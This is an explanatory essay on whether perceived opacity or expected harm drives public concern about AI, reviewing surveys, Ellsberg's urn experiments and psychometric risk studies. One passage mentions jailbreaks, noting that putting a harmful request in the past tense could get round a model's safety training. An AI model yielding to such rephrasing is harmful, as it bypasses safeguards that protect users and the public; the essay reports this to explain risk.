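# Does Perceived Opacity or Expected Harm Drive Public Concern about AI?

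## The question and what would count as an answer

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is how worried people say they are about AI, for themselves or for society. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of US adults in June 2026 felt more concerned than excited about the increasing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Percentages vary with the question asked, but Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys, each with a random sample, and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

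One explanation is that people fear AI because they cannot see how it works. The rival explanation is that they expect it to do harm, and would still worry even if they understood how it worked. Good explanations of how AI works should calm people if opacity drives their concern, but will do little if expected harm drives it, unless they also change what people think AI is likely to do.

Expected harm here means the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity, as the person judges them. A perceived 1% chance of losing $10,000 and a perceived 10% chance of losing $1,000 both have an expected harm of $100. Perceived opacity is the sense that one cannot find out or understand how an AI system reaches its outputs. Both are separate from concern, and concern is separate from trust and from willingness to use AI, since many people could worry about a chatbot and still use it every day.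 Even the Pew figure is an imperfect measure of concern, because Pew Research Center asked people to weigh concern against excitement. The figure could change because people became less excited, even if they were no more worried.

### Three kinds of opacity

The word "opaque" covers at least three situations, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

In the most familiar kind of opacity, the user cannot see why a system decided as it did, though the system itself may be quite simple. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, recall a case from the Covid-19 pandemic in which administrators got vaccines ahead of frontline healthcare workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula written by hand. Specialists could have explained it in minutes, so the public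 lacked knowledge that others had (lay ignorance).

Today's large AI models also involve expert ignorance, meaning that nobody, including the developers, can fully explain how the model works. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts these models with ordinary software, which does what it does because a programmer wrote that behaviour in. He compares training a model to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions and the detailed structure emerges by itself. Anthropic's researchers had by then identified more than 30 million "features", or patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly states that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input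 leads to a particular output, and that their tools for doing so rest on major simplifications.

AI can also be opaque because companies withhold information. They know what data they trained on and how their models performed in internal safety tests, but they keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition changed its criteria, which may explain part of the drop. Even if a company published everything it knows and scored 100, its engineers still might not be able to explain why its model gave a particular answer.

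A person who tells a pollster "I don't know how AI works" could mean any of these, so the answer alone does not show whether a plain-language leaflet, a scientific breakthrough or a disclosure law would help.

### Three hypotheses

Opacity and harm could relate to concern in at least three ways. The *direct* hypothesis is that opacity itself makes people uneasy, whatever harm they expect. The *mediated* hypothesis is that opacity makes people expect more harm, which makes them worry. The *harm-only* hypothesis is that opacity matters little, and people worry about consequences, such as losing work to machines, that would be just as likely if everyone understood the system.

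*Employees' Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences' Transparency and Opacity* (2023) proposes a workplace version of the mediated hypothesis, in which employees who face an opaque system fear that it will go out of control and therefore see more threat than opportunity in it.

| Evidence | Direct | Mediated | Harm-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | People who find AI more opaque worry more, even among those who expect equal harm | People who find AI more opaque worry more, but the link fades among those who expect equal harm | Expected harm goes with concern; opacity adds little |
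| Stated reasons | "I can't understand it" is complaint enough | "Nobody could see a failure coming" | Jobs, misuse, errors, with no mention of how the system works |
| Informed people | Worry less, if what they learn makes AI feel less opaque | Worry more or less, depending on what they learn about failures | Understanding the mechanism makes little difference |
| People who get an explanation | Worry less, whatever the explanation reveals | Worry less after good news and more after bad news | Hardly change, because the harms they fear do not depend on the mechanism |

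Some rows can separate the hypotheses better than others. Stated reasons are weak evidence, partly because people may not know their own reasons and partly because "nobody understands it" fits the direct and the mediated hypotheses equally well. Comparisons of informed and uninformed people are hard to interpret because someone who studies AI loses some lay ignorance but also discovers how much expert ignorance there is. If they end up just as worried as before, the two effects may have cancelled out.

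The three can also be true together, for different people or different uses of AI, so the realistic question is how much of the concern each accounts for.

### Why opacity can be a good reason to expect harm

The mediated hypothesis makes "opacity rather than harm" a partly false choice. If nobody can inspect a system, it may be sensible to think the system is more likely to fail.

Amodei, writing from inside the industry, says people are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand their own models, and that they are "right to be concerned". He argues that many of the risks come from this opacity, because developers who cannot see what produces a model's behaviour cannot predict bad behaviour well, and so struggle to rule it out. His example is the jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it should refuse. There are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, and the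 only way to discover one is to try it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers found that simply putting a harmful request into the past tense could get round a model's safety training. The report compares AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance about specific harmful behaviours in AI.

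Amodei has an interest here, since his company invests heavily in interpretability (the study of models' inner workings) and hopes to profit from it. There is also a real objection that people rely on many things they do not understand in detail. Amodei himself lists economies and the human brain. A long record of good performance can substitute for an explanation, but only under conditions like those in which the record was collected. Nussberger and colleagues give the example of a drug that works although nobody knows why. It may be fine for years, then cause dangerous side effects when a doctor prescribes it with another drug. Opacity therefore matters most when a system is new or has to work in unfamiliar conditions, as is the case for much of current AI.

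A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a person is unsure whether an AI system fails in 0.1% of uses or in 5%, cannot look inside it, and gives each possibility equal weight. The person's estimate of the chance of failure is then

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.55%.

If each failure costs $1,000, expected harm is $25.50 per use. It would have been $1 if the person had accepted the developer's figure of 0.1%. So learning that nobody can verify that figure can raise expected harm about 25 times, even though the system hasn't changed and the person is being rational. It can also lower expected harm, since someone who had assumed a 5% failure rate should worry less after learning that 0.1% is just as likely.

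Now let an inspector open the system up. If the inspection settles the matter, the estimate drops to 0.1% or climbs to 5%, and expected harm becomes $1 or $50. If the inspector is right only 80% of the time, the movement is smaller. A favourable report gives

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%,

and an unfavourable one gives 4.02%. At the outset the two reports are equally likely, and their average is 2.55%, which is where the person started. That is no accident of the numbers. A person with consistent beliefs cannot expect in advance that an inspection will be reassuring, because if they did, they should have lowered their estimate already. This is why the mediated hypothesis gives no general promise that explaining AI will calm people. It depends on what the explanation turns up.

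### Ellsberg's urns

Suppose the same person then encounters a different system, whose failure rate is known from years of records to be 2.55%. For a single use, the two systems have the same expected harm. If the person still worries more about the one with the uncertain rate, expected harm cannot explain the difference. A likely explanation is what economists call ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones.

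The classic demonstration comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on within either urn. But whether the bet is on red or black, most would rather draw from Urn II.

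No set of probabilities can explain these choices. People who prefer Urn II for both red and black act as if the chance of drawing each colour from Urn I were below 50%, but the two chances must add up to 100%. After drawing a sample of two or four balls from Urn I, half red and half black, people became somewhat readier to bet on it, but they would still pay much less to do so than to bet on Urn II.

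Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. But when the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", many of the same people choose "black or yellow", even though adding yellow to both bets should not change which is better. Both times, they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, which is one in three for red and two in three for black or yellow.

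Ellsberg argued that people respond to the quality of their information as well as to the odds it suggests. He called this quality ambiguity and said it depends on how much information there is, how reliable it is and how consistent it is. He expected ambiguity to matter well beyond bets on draws from urns, and his examples of ambiguous prospects included the results of research and development.

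He had gathered his answers informally, but later experiments confirmed that people do depart from the standard theory in this way, as *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* recounts. Urn tasks remain among the most common tests of ambiguity aversion, according to *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026). The strength of the effect is less certain. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the point where people are indifferent between a bet with known odds and an ambiguous one, and found ambiguity aversion only as a secondary effect.

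Ambiguity aversion is a plausible mechanism for the direct hypothesis, but there is little evidence that it shapes attitudes to AI. Hitsuwari and Takano (2025), in *Associating attitudes towards AI and ambiguity*, surveyed 554 people in Japan and measured their acceptance and fear of AI and several attitudes to ambiguity. Discomfort with ambiguity was one of the attitudes that predicted their answers about AI. But people who dislike ambiguity may also expect more harm from AI, in which case the mediated hypothesis would also explain the correlation. Another of the attitudes, absolutism, was associated with both more acceptance and more fear, which is hard to reconcile with any simple account in which ambiguity causes fear.

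### What a test has to do

To tell the hypotheses apart, a study has to vary opacity while holding expected harm constant, or measure the two separately. Many questionnaires do neither. *Risk perception and generative AI discontinuance intention* (2026), for example, uses a scale for perceived risk of misinformation that includes one item about the lack of transparency in an AI system's sources and another about incorrect information. Once a researcher adds these items into one score, no analysis of that score can separate opacity from error.

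Nussberger and colleagues came closer, in seven studies with 2,475 participants. They asked how important it was that an AI system be explainable "even if it performs accurately", which takes at least some of the expected harm out of the question, and people still cared about explainability. In one study, participants considered systems with stated accuracies from 60% to 90%. They rated explainability as more than moderately important at every level, though slightly less so for the more accurate systems. When participants had to trade explainability against accuracy, they leaned towards accuracy, and more strongly where the stakes were high. This choice was somewhat loaded, because the far end of the slider was a fully explainable system that was "not at all accurate". In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), two British citizens' juries of 18 people each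 also put accuracy first in healthcare, but outside healthcare they valued explainability as much as accuracy or more.

These results suggest that people want explanations for reasons beyond the error rate, but will often give them up in exchange for fewer errors. They do not settle what drives concern, because neither project measured concern. People can rate an explanation as important, or vote for the more explainable system, without being worried. Accuracy is also only part of expected harm, because two systems that are right 90% of the time can make mistakes of very different severity.

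A better experiment would give everyone the same failure rate and the same consequences, tell half of them that nobody can explain the system, and then ask everyone how worried they are. It would also have to ask what failure rate they believe, since people who hear that nobody can explain the system may stop trusting the stated one. Any difference in worry that remained between the two groups among people with the same beliefs about harm would count for the direct hypothesis. This design cannot test the mediated hypothesis, that opacity raises concern by raising expected harm, because it holds expected harm fixed. To test that, an experiment has to vary only the opacity, leave the failure rate and consequences unstated, and record whether people's estimates of harm rise along with their concern.

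Surveys are cheaper and can measure perceived opacity, expected harm and concern in the same people. But people may call AI opaque because they are already worried about it. And if a survey measures expected harm with a single vague question, researchers will miss some of the effect of expected harm on concern and may wrongly attribute it to opacity.

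## What studies of other hazards found about dread and unknown risk

The idea that people fear what they do not understand predates modern AI. In the popular version given by Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, people are likely to be more afraid of risks that are harder to understand, such as nuclear power and industrial chemicals. Psychologists have studied the question since the 1970s by having people rate many hazards on many scales, a method called the psychometric paradigm. They usually summarize the ratings with two dimensions. Dread risk is high for hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. Unknown risk is high for hazards that feel new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood. Dread predicted perceived risk much better than unknown risk did, though the two are harder to separate than most summaries suggest.

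### From ratings to a map

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues began with a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Their 76 participants in Oregon came from the League of Women Voters, a civic group. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, keeping the procedure as close to the original as they could.

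Some participants judged the benefits of each hazard and others judged its risks. Those judging risk considered the chance of dying, put the 30 hazards in order, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest against it, so a hazard that seemed twice as risky got a 20. Everyone then rated every hazard from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
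- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
- how precisely science knows it
- whether skill or care can control it
- whether it is new
- whether it kills one person at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Averaging across participants leaves a table with 30 rows and nine columns, and many of the columns rise and fall together. In the 2013 data, for example, risks that were unknown to the people exposed also tended to be unknown to science, with a correlation of 0.85. Factor analysis is a way to find a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could produce these correlations. A scale's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two. The average of a factor's nine squared loadings is the share of the variation in the ratings that it accounts for. The dread factor in 2013 had its largest loadings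 on dread (0.90), lack of control (0.88) and catastrophe (0.85). Its squared loadings add up to 3.31, so it accounted for 3.31 / 9, or 37%, of the variation. The unknown factor accounted for another 47%.

Finally, the researchers score each hazard on both factors and plot it. Nuclear power scored very high on both in 1978. The best-known plot of this kind, in Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), shows 81 hazards, based on ratings on 18 scales.

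Researchers choose the names for the factors that a factor analysis produces, and the names they now use fit the 1978 results only loosely. The dread scale loaded slightly more on what is now called the unknown factor (0.67) than on the dread factor (0.60).

### Which factor predicted perceived risk

In 1978, only two of the nine scales correlated significantly with perceived risk: dread (0.64) and how likely a mishap was to be fatal (0.67). (Fox-Glassman and Weber print the second figure with a minus sign, but their own data point to a positive relationship.) Newness had almost no correlation with perceived risk (0.05). The correlation for lack of knowledge among the people exposed was −0.20, so if anything, participants saw less risk in hazards that those people knew less about.

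*Rating the Risks*, a 1979 follow-up, added students, members of a local club and risk experts. The experts' risk ratings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused per year. Ordinary people's ratings followed deaths only moderately, but the researchers could predict the League members' and students' ratings almost perfectly, without needing a knowledge scale, from dread, lethality, and people's own estimates of the deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous year. All of these except dread concern how many people would die or how likely death would be.

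People who rated nuclear power as very risky often expected it to do a great deal of harm. Almost 40% of respondents thought it would kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected 100,000 deaths or more. An official safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths.

In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted its risks reduced and strictly regulated. They called dread the most important factor and described no such pattern for unknown risk.

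In the 2013 repeat, unknown risk did predict perceived risk, but in the opposite direction to the popular theory. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered both factors into one model, perceived risk rose by 4.4 points for each one-unit rise in dread and fell by 4.5 points for each one-unit rise in unknown risk. Together the factors explained 60% of the differences between hazards. The ratings for six of the 30 hazards help explain the negative result for unknown risk. The first four columns of ratings run from 1 to 7, and the least risky hazard on each person's list scored 10 for perceived risk.

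| Hazard | Unknown to people exposed | Unknown to science | Dread | Likely to be fatal | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 1.78 | 1.97 | 4.36 | 5.53 | 77 |
| Nuclear power | 3.59 | 2.47 | 5.28 | 5.71 | 64 |
| Smoking | 1.79 | 1.86 | 2.69 | 5.08 | 56 |
| X-rays | 3.89 | 2.32 | 2.49 | 3.19 | 20 |
| Vaccinations | 4.27 | 2.68 | 2.57 | 3.28 | 20 |
| Food colouring | 5.04 | 3.23 | 2.06 | 2.60 | 17 |

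Nuclear power and X-rays both involve radiation, and participants thought their risks were about equally well known to the people exposed and to scientists. But the two differed enormously on dread and fatality, and participants rated nuclear power as more than three times as risky. Nuclear power had also come to seem much less unknown since 1978, falling to 10th of the 30 hazards on that factor, but it still ranked second for perceived risk. The comparison with 1978 is only suggestive because the two samples were different.

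The negative relationship could arise just because the list includes familiar, deadly hazards such as smoking and obscure, mild ones such as food colouring, so it doesn't show that ignorance calms people down. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's model with all nine scales, newer hazards had higher risk ratings, by about 14 points for each point on the scale. But with nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards, the sign of such an estimate can depend on what else is in the model.

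People did accept less risk from hazards that scored higher on unknown risk, while dread had no clear effect on how much they accepted. Participants said how many times safer each hazard would have to become to be acceptable, and the researchers divided its perceived risk by that number. Motor vehicles, for example, scored 50 for perceived risk and had to become 7.9 times safer, so their acceptable level was 6.3. But the two factors explained only 21% of the differences in acceptable risk between hazards, and part of the result is arithmetic, because hazards with a low perceived risk start with a lower number to divide.

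### What the two factors leave unclear

These results lean toward expected harm over opacity as the explanation for public concern, but dread and unknown risk are imperfect measures of the two.

Dread overlaps with expected harm because it partly measures severity. A hazard scores higher on dread if people think an accident would be fatal and would kill many at once. Participants were also rating the risk of *dying*, which helps explain why fatal hazards ranked highest. The overlap is even larger in *Laypeople's and experts' risk perception of cloud computing services* (Elena and Johnson, 2015). Among 81 laypeople, dread predicted perceived risk much more strongly than unknown risk did (standardised coefficients of 0.85 and 0.26). But the study's "dread" factor consisted mainly of the probability of a security incident, the severity of its effects and worry about the risks. The first two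 are the components of expected harm. The analysis also covered only 13 services and devices.

Unknown risk is about whether people know the risks, whereas perceived opacity is about whether they can find out how a system works. People can have one kind of knowledge without the other. Most drivers know that cars crash, but few could explain a gearbox. Someone could also understand how a chatbot predicts the next word without knowing how it will affect the job market. So a weak effect of unknown risk does not show whether explaining a mechanism reduces perceived risk, and neither would a strong one.

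The two knowledge scales separate lay ignorance from expert ignorance. For food colouring, antibiotics and vaccinations, participants thought that science knew the risks better than the people exposed to them did, by more than 1.5 points on the seven-point scale. That gap might be much smaller for today's AI models, which even their developers cannot fully explain. A single question about whether AI is "well understood" would not distinguish between the public's ignorance and the experts'.

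### Accidents as warnings

Slovic and his colleagues also gave unknown risk a role that the correlations above would not show. They were trying to estimate how much an accident disturbs society. A common approach made the impact proportional to Nᵃ, where N is the number of deaths and *a* is greater than 1, so that one large accident counts for more than many small ones with the same total deaths. If *a* is 1.5, a single accident that kills 100 people counts as 1,000, while 100 accidents that kill one person each count as 100 in total.

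The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania does not fit any formula of this kind. It killed nobody at the time, and Slovic and colleagues expected few if any later deaths from cancer. With N at or near zero, the formula gives almost no impact, whatever the value of *a*. Yet the accident damaged the whole nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues argued that accidents carry information about future trouble. A train crash can kill dozens of people without changing what people believe about trains, but after a minor reactor accident, people may conclude that the engineers do not have the technology under control and that something worse is coming. Researchers call this an accident's signal value, and it should be highest when people both dread a hazard and think that nobody fully understands it.

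The failure-rate example from the previous section shows why this can be a sensible reaction. Suppose again that a person thinks a system fails in either 0.1% or 5% of uses, with equal probability, so the estimate is 2.55%. Then it fails the first time they use it. A failure is 50 times as likely if the true rate is 5%, so the probability of the higher rate jumps from 50% to 98%, and the new estimate is

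0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 0.1% = 4.9%.

If the person had known from long records that the rate was 2.55%, the same failure would not have changed the estimate. The two systems start with the same expected harm, but one accident almost doubles it for the poorly understood system.

This is a version of the mediated hypothesis, in which opacity raises concern by raising expected harm. It also predicts that opacity may have little visible effect until something goes wrong. But the evidence from Three Mile Island is thin. It is one case, which Slovic and colleagues called anecdotal, and it shows what happened to an industry rather than how worried individuals were. Nuclear power also rated extremely high on dread, so the case cannot show what unknown risk contributed by itself. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) also asked why events that experts consider minor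 can cause strong public concern, but they looked for the answer in social and cultural processes as well as psychological ones.

### Averages and individuals

Lennart Sjöberg, a risk researcher at the Stockholm School of Economics, has been the most persistent critic of the psychometric paradigm. In *Factors in Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (2000) called it probably the leading theory in the field but estimated that it explains only about 20% of the variance in raw data. *A discussion of the limitations of the psychometric and cultural theory approaches* gives the same figure and calls the model's apparent success a "statistical illusion" that comes from analysing averages.

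How can a model explain most of the variation in one analysis and a fifth of it in another? Suppose that 20% of the variation in single ratings comes from differences between hazards that everyone agrees on, and 80% comes from personal disagreement and noise. If you average the ratings of 75 people, the agreed part stays at 20, but the rest largely cancels out and shrinks to 80 / 75, or about 1.1. The agreed part is now

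20 / (20 + 1.1) = 95%

of the variation. A model that captures it perfectly will explain 95% of the averages and still only 20% of what individuals said.

I would not call the higher number an illusion if it is attached to the right question.

Averages can explain why people in general rate nuclear power as riskier than bicycles, but not why one person worries about nuclear power more than her neighbour does. The debate about AI is mostly about this second kind of difference, because people disagree about a single hazard. The two kinds of difference could even run in opposite directions: people might rate unknown hazards lower on the whole while, for any particular hazard, those who feel they know least about it worry most.

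*Participant-focused analysis* (2008) defended the psychometric paradigm against its critics, concluding that the paradigm's factors explain more about individual participants than researchers had thought. But one of the two factors in that analysis was catastrophic potential, and the other was social and personal exposure. Neither is about knowledge, so the finding supports the paradigm more than it supports the idea that people fear the unknown.

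### Tampering with nature, and feelings

Sjöberg also thought the standard scales left out an important factor, the belief that a technology tampers with nature. *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (2000) reported two studies, one about nuclear waste and the other about a disaster like Chernobyl. This belief predicted perceived risk much better than the traditional dimensions did, and they lost most or all of their predictive power when it was added to the same equation. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), Sjöberg concluded from several decades of work that novelty matters little and that researchers had measured dread badly.

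The objection that a technology tampers with nature does not fit neatly under either opacity or expected harm. Some people who raise it may be predicting disaster, while others may think the technology is wrong however well it turns out. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, listed tampering among the elements missing from accounts of how people come to accept technology. It is unclear whether tampering matters as much for AI as for nuclear waste, but a survey with questions only about understanding and harm could miss such objections.

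According to the affect heuristic, people judge both the risks and the benefits of something partly by their overall good or bad feeling about it. Someone who dislikes nuclear power will then tend to rate it as dangerous and not very useful, although a technology can be both dangerous and useful. Slovic and colleagues describe an analysis that sorted people by how they combined the two judgements. "Polarized" people saw highly beneficial activities as low in risk and vice versa, as the heuristic predicts, but "trade-off" people saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial. Fear may matter less than one would expect, since *Specifying Factors in Radiation Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 2000) found it only rather weakly related to perceived risk.

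If people do use the heuristic, any argument based on correlations between ratings is weaker. A person with a bad feeling about AI might call it incomprehensible, dangerous and useless. Perceived opacity and perceived risk would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

### The Basel Risk Norms

Thirty hazards are too few to settle how many dimensions there are, and the choice of hazards can affect the result. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, built a much larger dataset of 1,004 risks, the Basel Risk Norms. They started with more than 10,000 nouns and verbs and used human votes and language software to pick out the ones people could plausibly regard as risks. One group of 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 of the items were, on a scale from −100 to 100. Another 2,360 people each rated 20 items on the nine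 traditional scales. Each item therefore received about 150 risk ratings and about 47 ratings on each traditional scale.

The nine scales predicted 81.8% of the variance in average perceived risk. The researchers tested the model on items they had not used to fit it, so overfitting does not explain the figure. The result does not refute Sjöberg's 20%, because it again describes averages rather than individuals. Adding data on which words people associate with each risk raised the figure to 91.0%. The information missing from the scales seemed to reflect feelings about the words and how common the words are.

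The structure of the ratings fits the traditional map less well. Hussain and colleagues used principal component analysis, which, like factor analysis, condenses many scales into a few dimensions. Two components accounted for almost 80% of the variance in the nine scales, but most of that came from the first. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first component had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk, so it alone could account for about two-thirds of the variance in perceived risk (0.82² = 0.67). It captured dread and fatality, as expected. But some of the scales that should have defined a separate unknown factor, including known–unknown and new–old, were related to the first component at least as strongly as to the second.

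The separation of dread and unknown risk into two axes may depend on using short lists of hazards. With a thousand risks, lack of knowledge falls partly on the same dimension as dread. This does not support the claim that people fear what they do not understand, because a scale can be strongly related to a dimension without having any effect of its own. But researchers cannot treat a hazard's position on the unknown axis as a measure of opacity independent of dread and harm, so they need to ask about each separately.

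Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 risks, but the article gives no separate ratings for it, so it does not show whether people rated AI high on dread, on lack of knowledge or on both. Participants finished their ratings on 10 October 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, so the AI entry in the open data is a baseline from before most people had tried a modern chatbot. Later ratings, such as those of generative AI by Italian workers, are a better guide to how people see AI now.

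## How people rate AI on dread and unknown risk

People find generative AI unfamiliar, but those who find it most unfamiliar do not see more risk in it. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the psychometric paradigm to generative AI and six other digital hazards. They surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in information technology (IT).

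Participants first rated how risky each hazard was, from 1 to 7, and then rated it on nine scales, which the researchers averaged into two scores. The dread score covers whether the harm is uncontrollable, involuntary and terrifying, whether it can be fatal, and whether it threatens many people. The unknown-risk score covers whether the effects are delayed, whether the risk is new, and whether workers and experts know about it. The last two columns below show how closely people's risk ratings for a hazard were related to their own dread and unknown-risk scores for it.

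| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Unknown risk | Correlation of perceived risk with dread | Correlation of perceived risk with unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 | 0.40 | −0.07 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 | 0.32 | −0.17 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
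| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 | 0.47 | −0.05 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

Generative AI scored highest on unknown risk, by almost a full point, but second lowest on perceived risk, above only internet browsing. It ranked fourth of the seven on dread.

The correlations are more informative than the averages because they compare people who rated the same hazard. In studies of other hazards, unknown risk went with lower perceived risk on average, but that result didn't show whether the people who feel they know least about a particular hazard see the most risk in it. For generative AI, there is no sign that they do. Dread shares 22% of its variation with the perceived risk of AI (0.47²), and unknown risk shares 0.25% (0.05²).

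With 300 people, how far could the true correlation be from −0.05? The usual method converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = −0.050, with a standard error of 1 / √(300 − 3) = 0.058.

The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between unknown risk and perceived risk is −0.050 ± 1.96 × 0.058, or about −0.16 to 0.06 after converting back to a correlation. Even at the upper end, unknown risk would share only 0.4% of its variation with perceived risk. For dread, the interval is 0.38 to 0.55, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

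Poor measurement probably doesn't explain the weak correlation either. Random noise in a scale shrinks its correlations, but even if half the variance in the unknown-risk scores were noise, the corrected correlation would be only −0.05 / √0.5 = −0.07. People also disagreed about how unknown AI was about as much as they disagreed about how unknown the other hazards were.

Carbone and colleagues still concluded that AI's unfamiliarity plays an important part in public concern, and they recommended making AI more familiar and explaining complex concepts in accessible language. But they did not measure concern, and their correlations give little reason to expect that making AI more familiar would lower its perceived risk. Their recommendations may be worth following for other reasons.

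### What the unknown-risk score leaves out

None of the nine scales measures whether people can see how the system works, so the near-zero correlation is evidence about unknown risks and only indirect evidence about perceived opacity.

The score also combines lay people's ignorance of the risks with experts' ignorance. People might find AI more alarming if experts do not know the risks, and less alarming if its effects are a long way off. Averaging the answers could hide both effects. The article gives no correlations for the separate scales, so this remains possible.

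Uncontrollability counts towards dread, and people may think AI is hard to control because nobody can see inside it. Some of the effect of opacity could therefore show up as an effect of dread. But the correlation of −0.05 between unknown risk and perceived risk is some evidence against this. It holds nothing else constant, so it should include any effect of unknown risk that works through dread. If not knowing the risks made people feel that AI was uncontrollable, and that feeling made them see more risk, the correlation should be positive unless an opposite effect cancelled this out.

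The survey's descriptions of the hazards also make AI's low risk rating hard to interpret. The survey described phishing, identity theft and credential theft as things cybercriminals do to their victims, but it described generative AI neutrally, as creating text, images and videos, with ChatGPT and similar products as examples. Internet browsing, the only hazard people rated as less risky than AI, also got a neutral description. So the result shows that people see less risk in a tool than in a crime, not that they think AI is safe. A list of cyber hazards also may not have made them think about unemployment or loss of control over powerful systems.

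Finally, Carbone and colleagues deliberately recruited about as many IT workers as other workers, which could distort the correlation. IT workers might find AI less unknown than others do but rate it as riskier because they have seen more go wrong. That difference would pull the overall correlation towards zero, even if people within each group who found AI more unknown also saw more risk in it. Separate figures for the two groups would show whether this happened, but the article reports only the combined ones.

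The article divides participants into four groups according to their dread and unknown-risk scores for all seven hazards. A group of 37 people, more than three-quarters of them IT workers, found AI the least unknown (4.07) but dreaded it more than average (4.67). Another group of 90 found it more unknown (4.52) and dreaded it less (4.10). These figures suggest that some people fear AI without finding it especially mysterious. However, the groups overlap heavily, with an average silhouette score (a measure of separation) of 0.10, where 1 would mean perfect separation.

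### Risk, benefit and likelihood

Carbone's participants judged generative AI as a single hazard, but people may feel very differently about a medical AI and a military one. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) showed each of 1,100 people in Germany a random 15 of their 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. The sample resembled the German population in age, gender, education and employment. Participants rated how likely each statement was to come true, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative overall, which the researchers called its value. The scores run from −100 to 100.

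| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Perceived risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7 | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |
| administers justice in legal matters | −28.7 | 64.6 | −26.0 | −43.3 |
| escapes human control | 18.1 | 57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| decides on important loans | 35.7 | 42.1 | −13.4 | −32.9 |
| explains its decisions | −0.1 | 11.3 | 15.9 | 5.6 |
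| improves our health | 19.7 | 5.2 | 31.1 | 23.8 |

Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the differences in value between statements. The standardized coefficients were −0.504 for risk and 0.710 for benefit, so if two statements were seen as equally beneficial but one as a standard deviation riskier, the riskier one's value would be about half a standard deviation lower.

A figure of 96.4% seems to leave almost no room for opacity or anything else, but like the high figures for other hazards, it describes averages, here of about 230 ratings for each statement. The published figures show how much this matters. Single ratings of value had a standard deviation of 57.8 points, while the 71 averages have one of about 21.3. Differences between statements therefore make up only

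(21.3 / 57.8)² = 14%

of the variation in single ratings. Risk and benefit explain nearly all of that 14%. The other 86%, which includes every disagreement between two people about the same statement, is not part of the calculation.

In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) used the same 71 statements with 52 people in Germany and 60 in China. Risk and benefit explained 84% of the differences in value in Germany and 63% in China. Each statement had only about a dozen ratings per country, so averaging would remove less of the noise. That may account for part of the drop, but not for the gap between the two countries.

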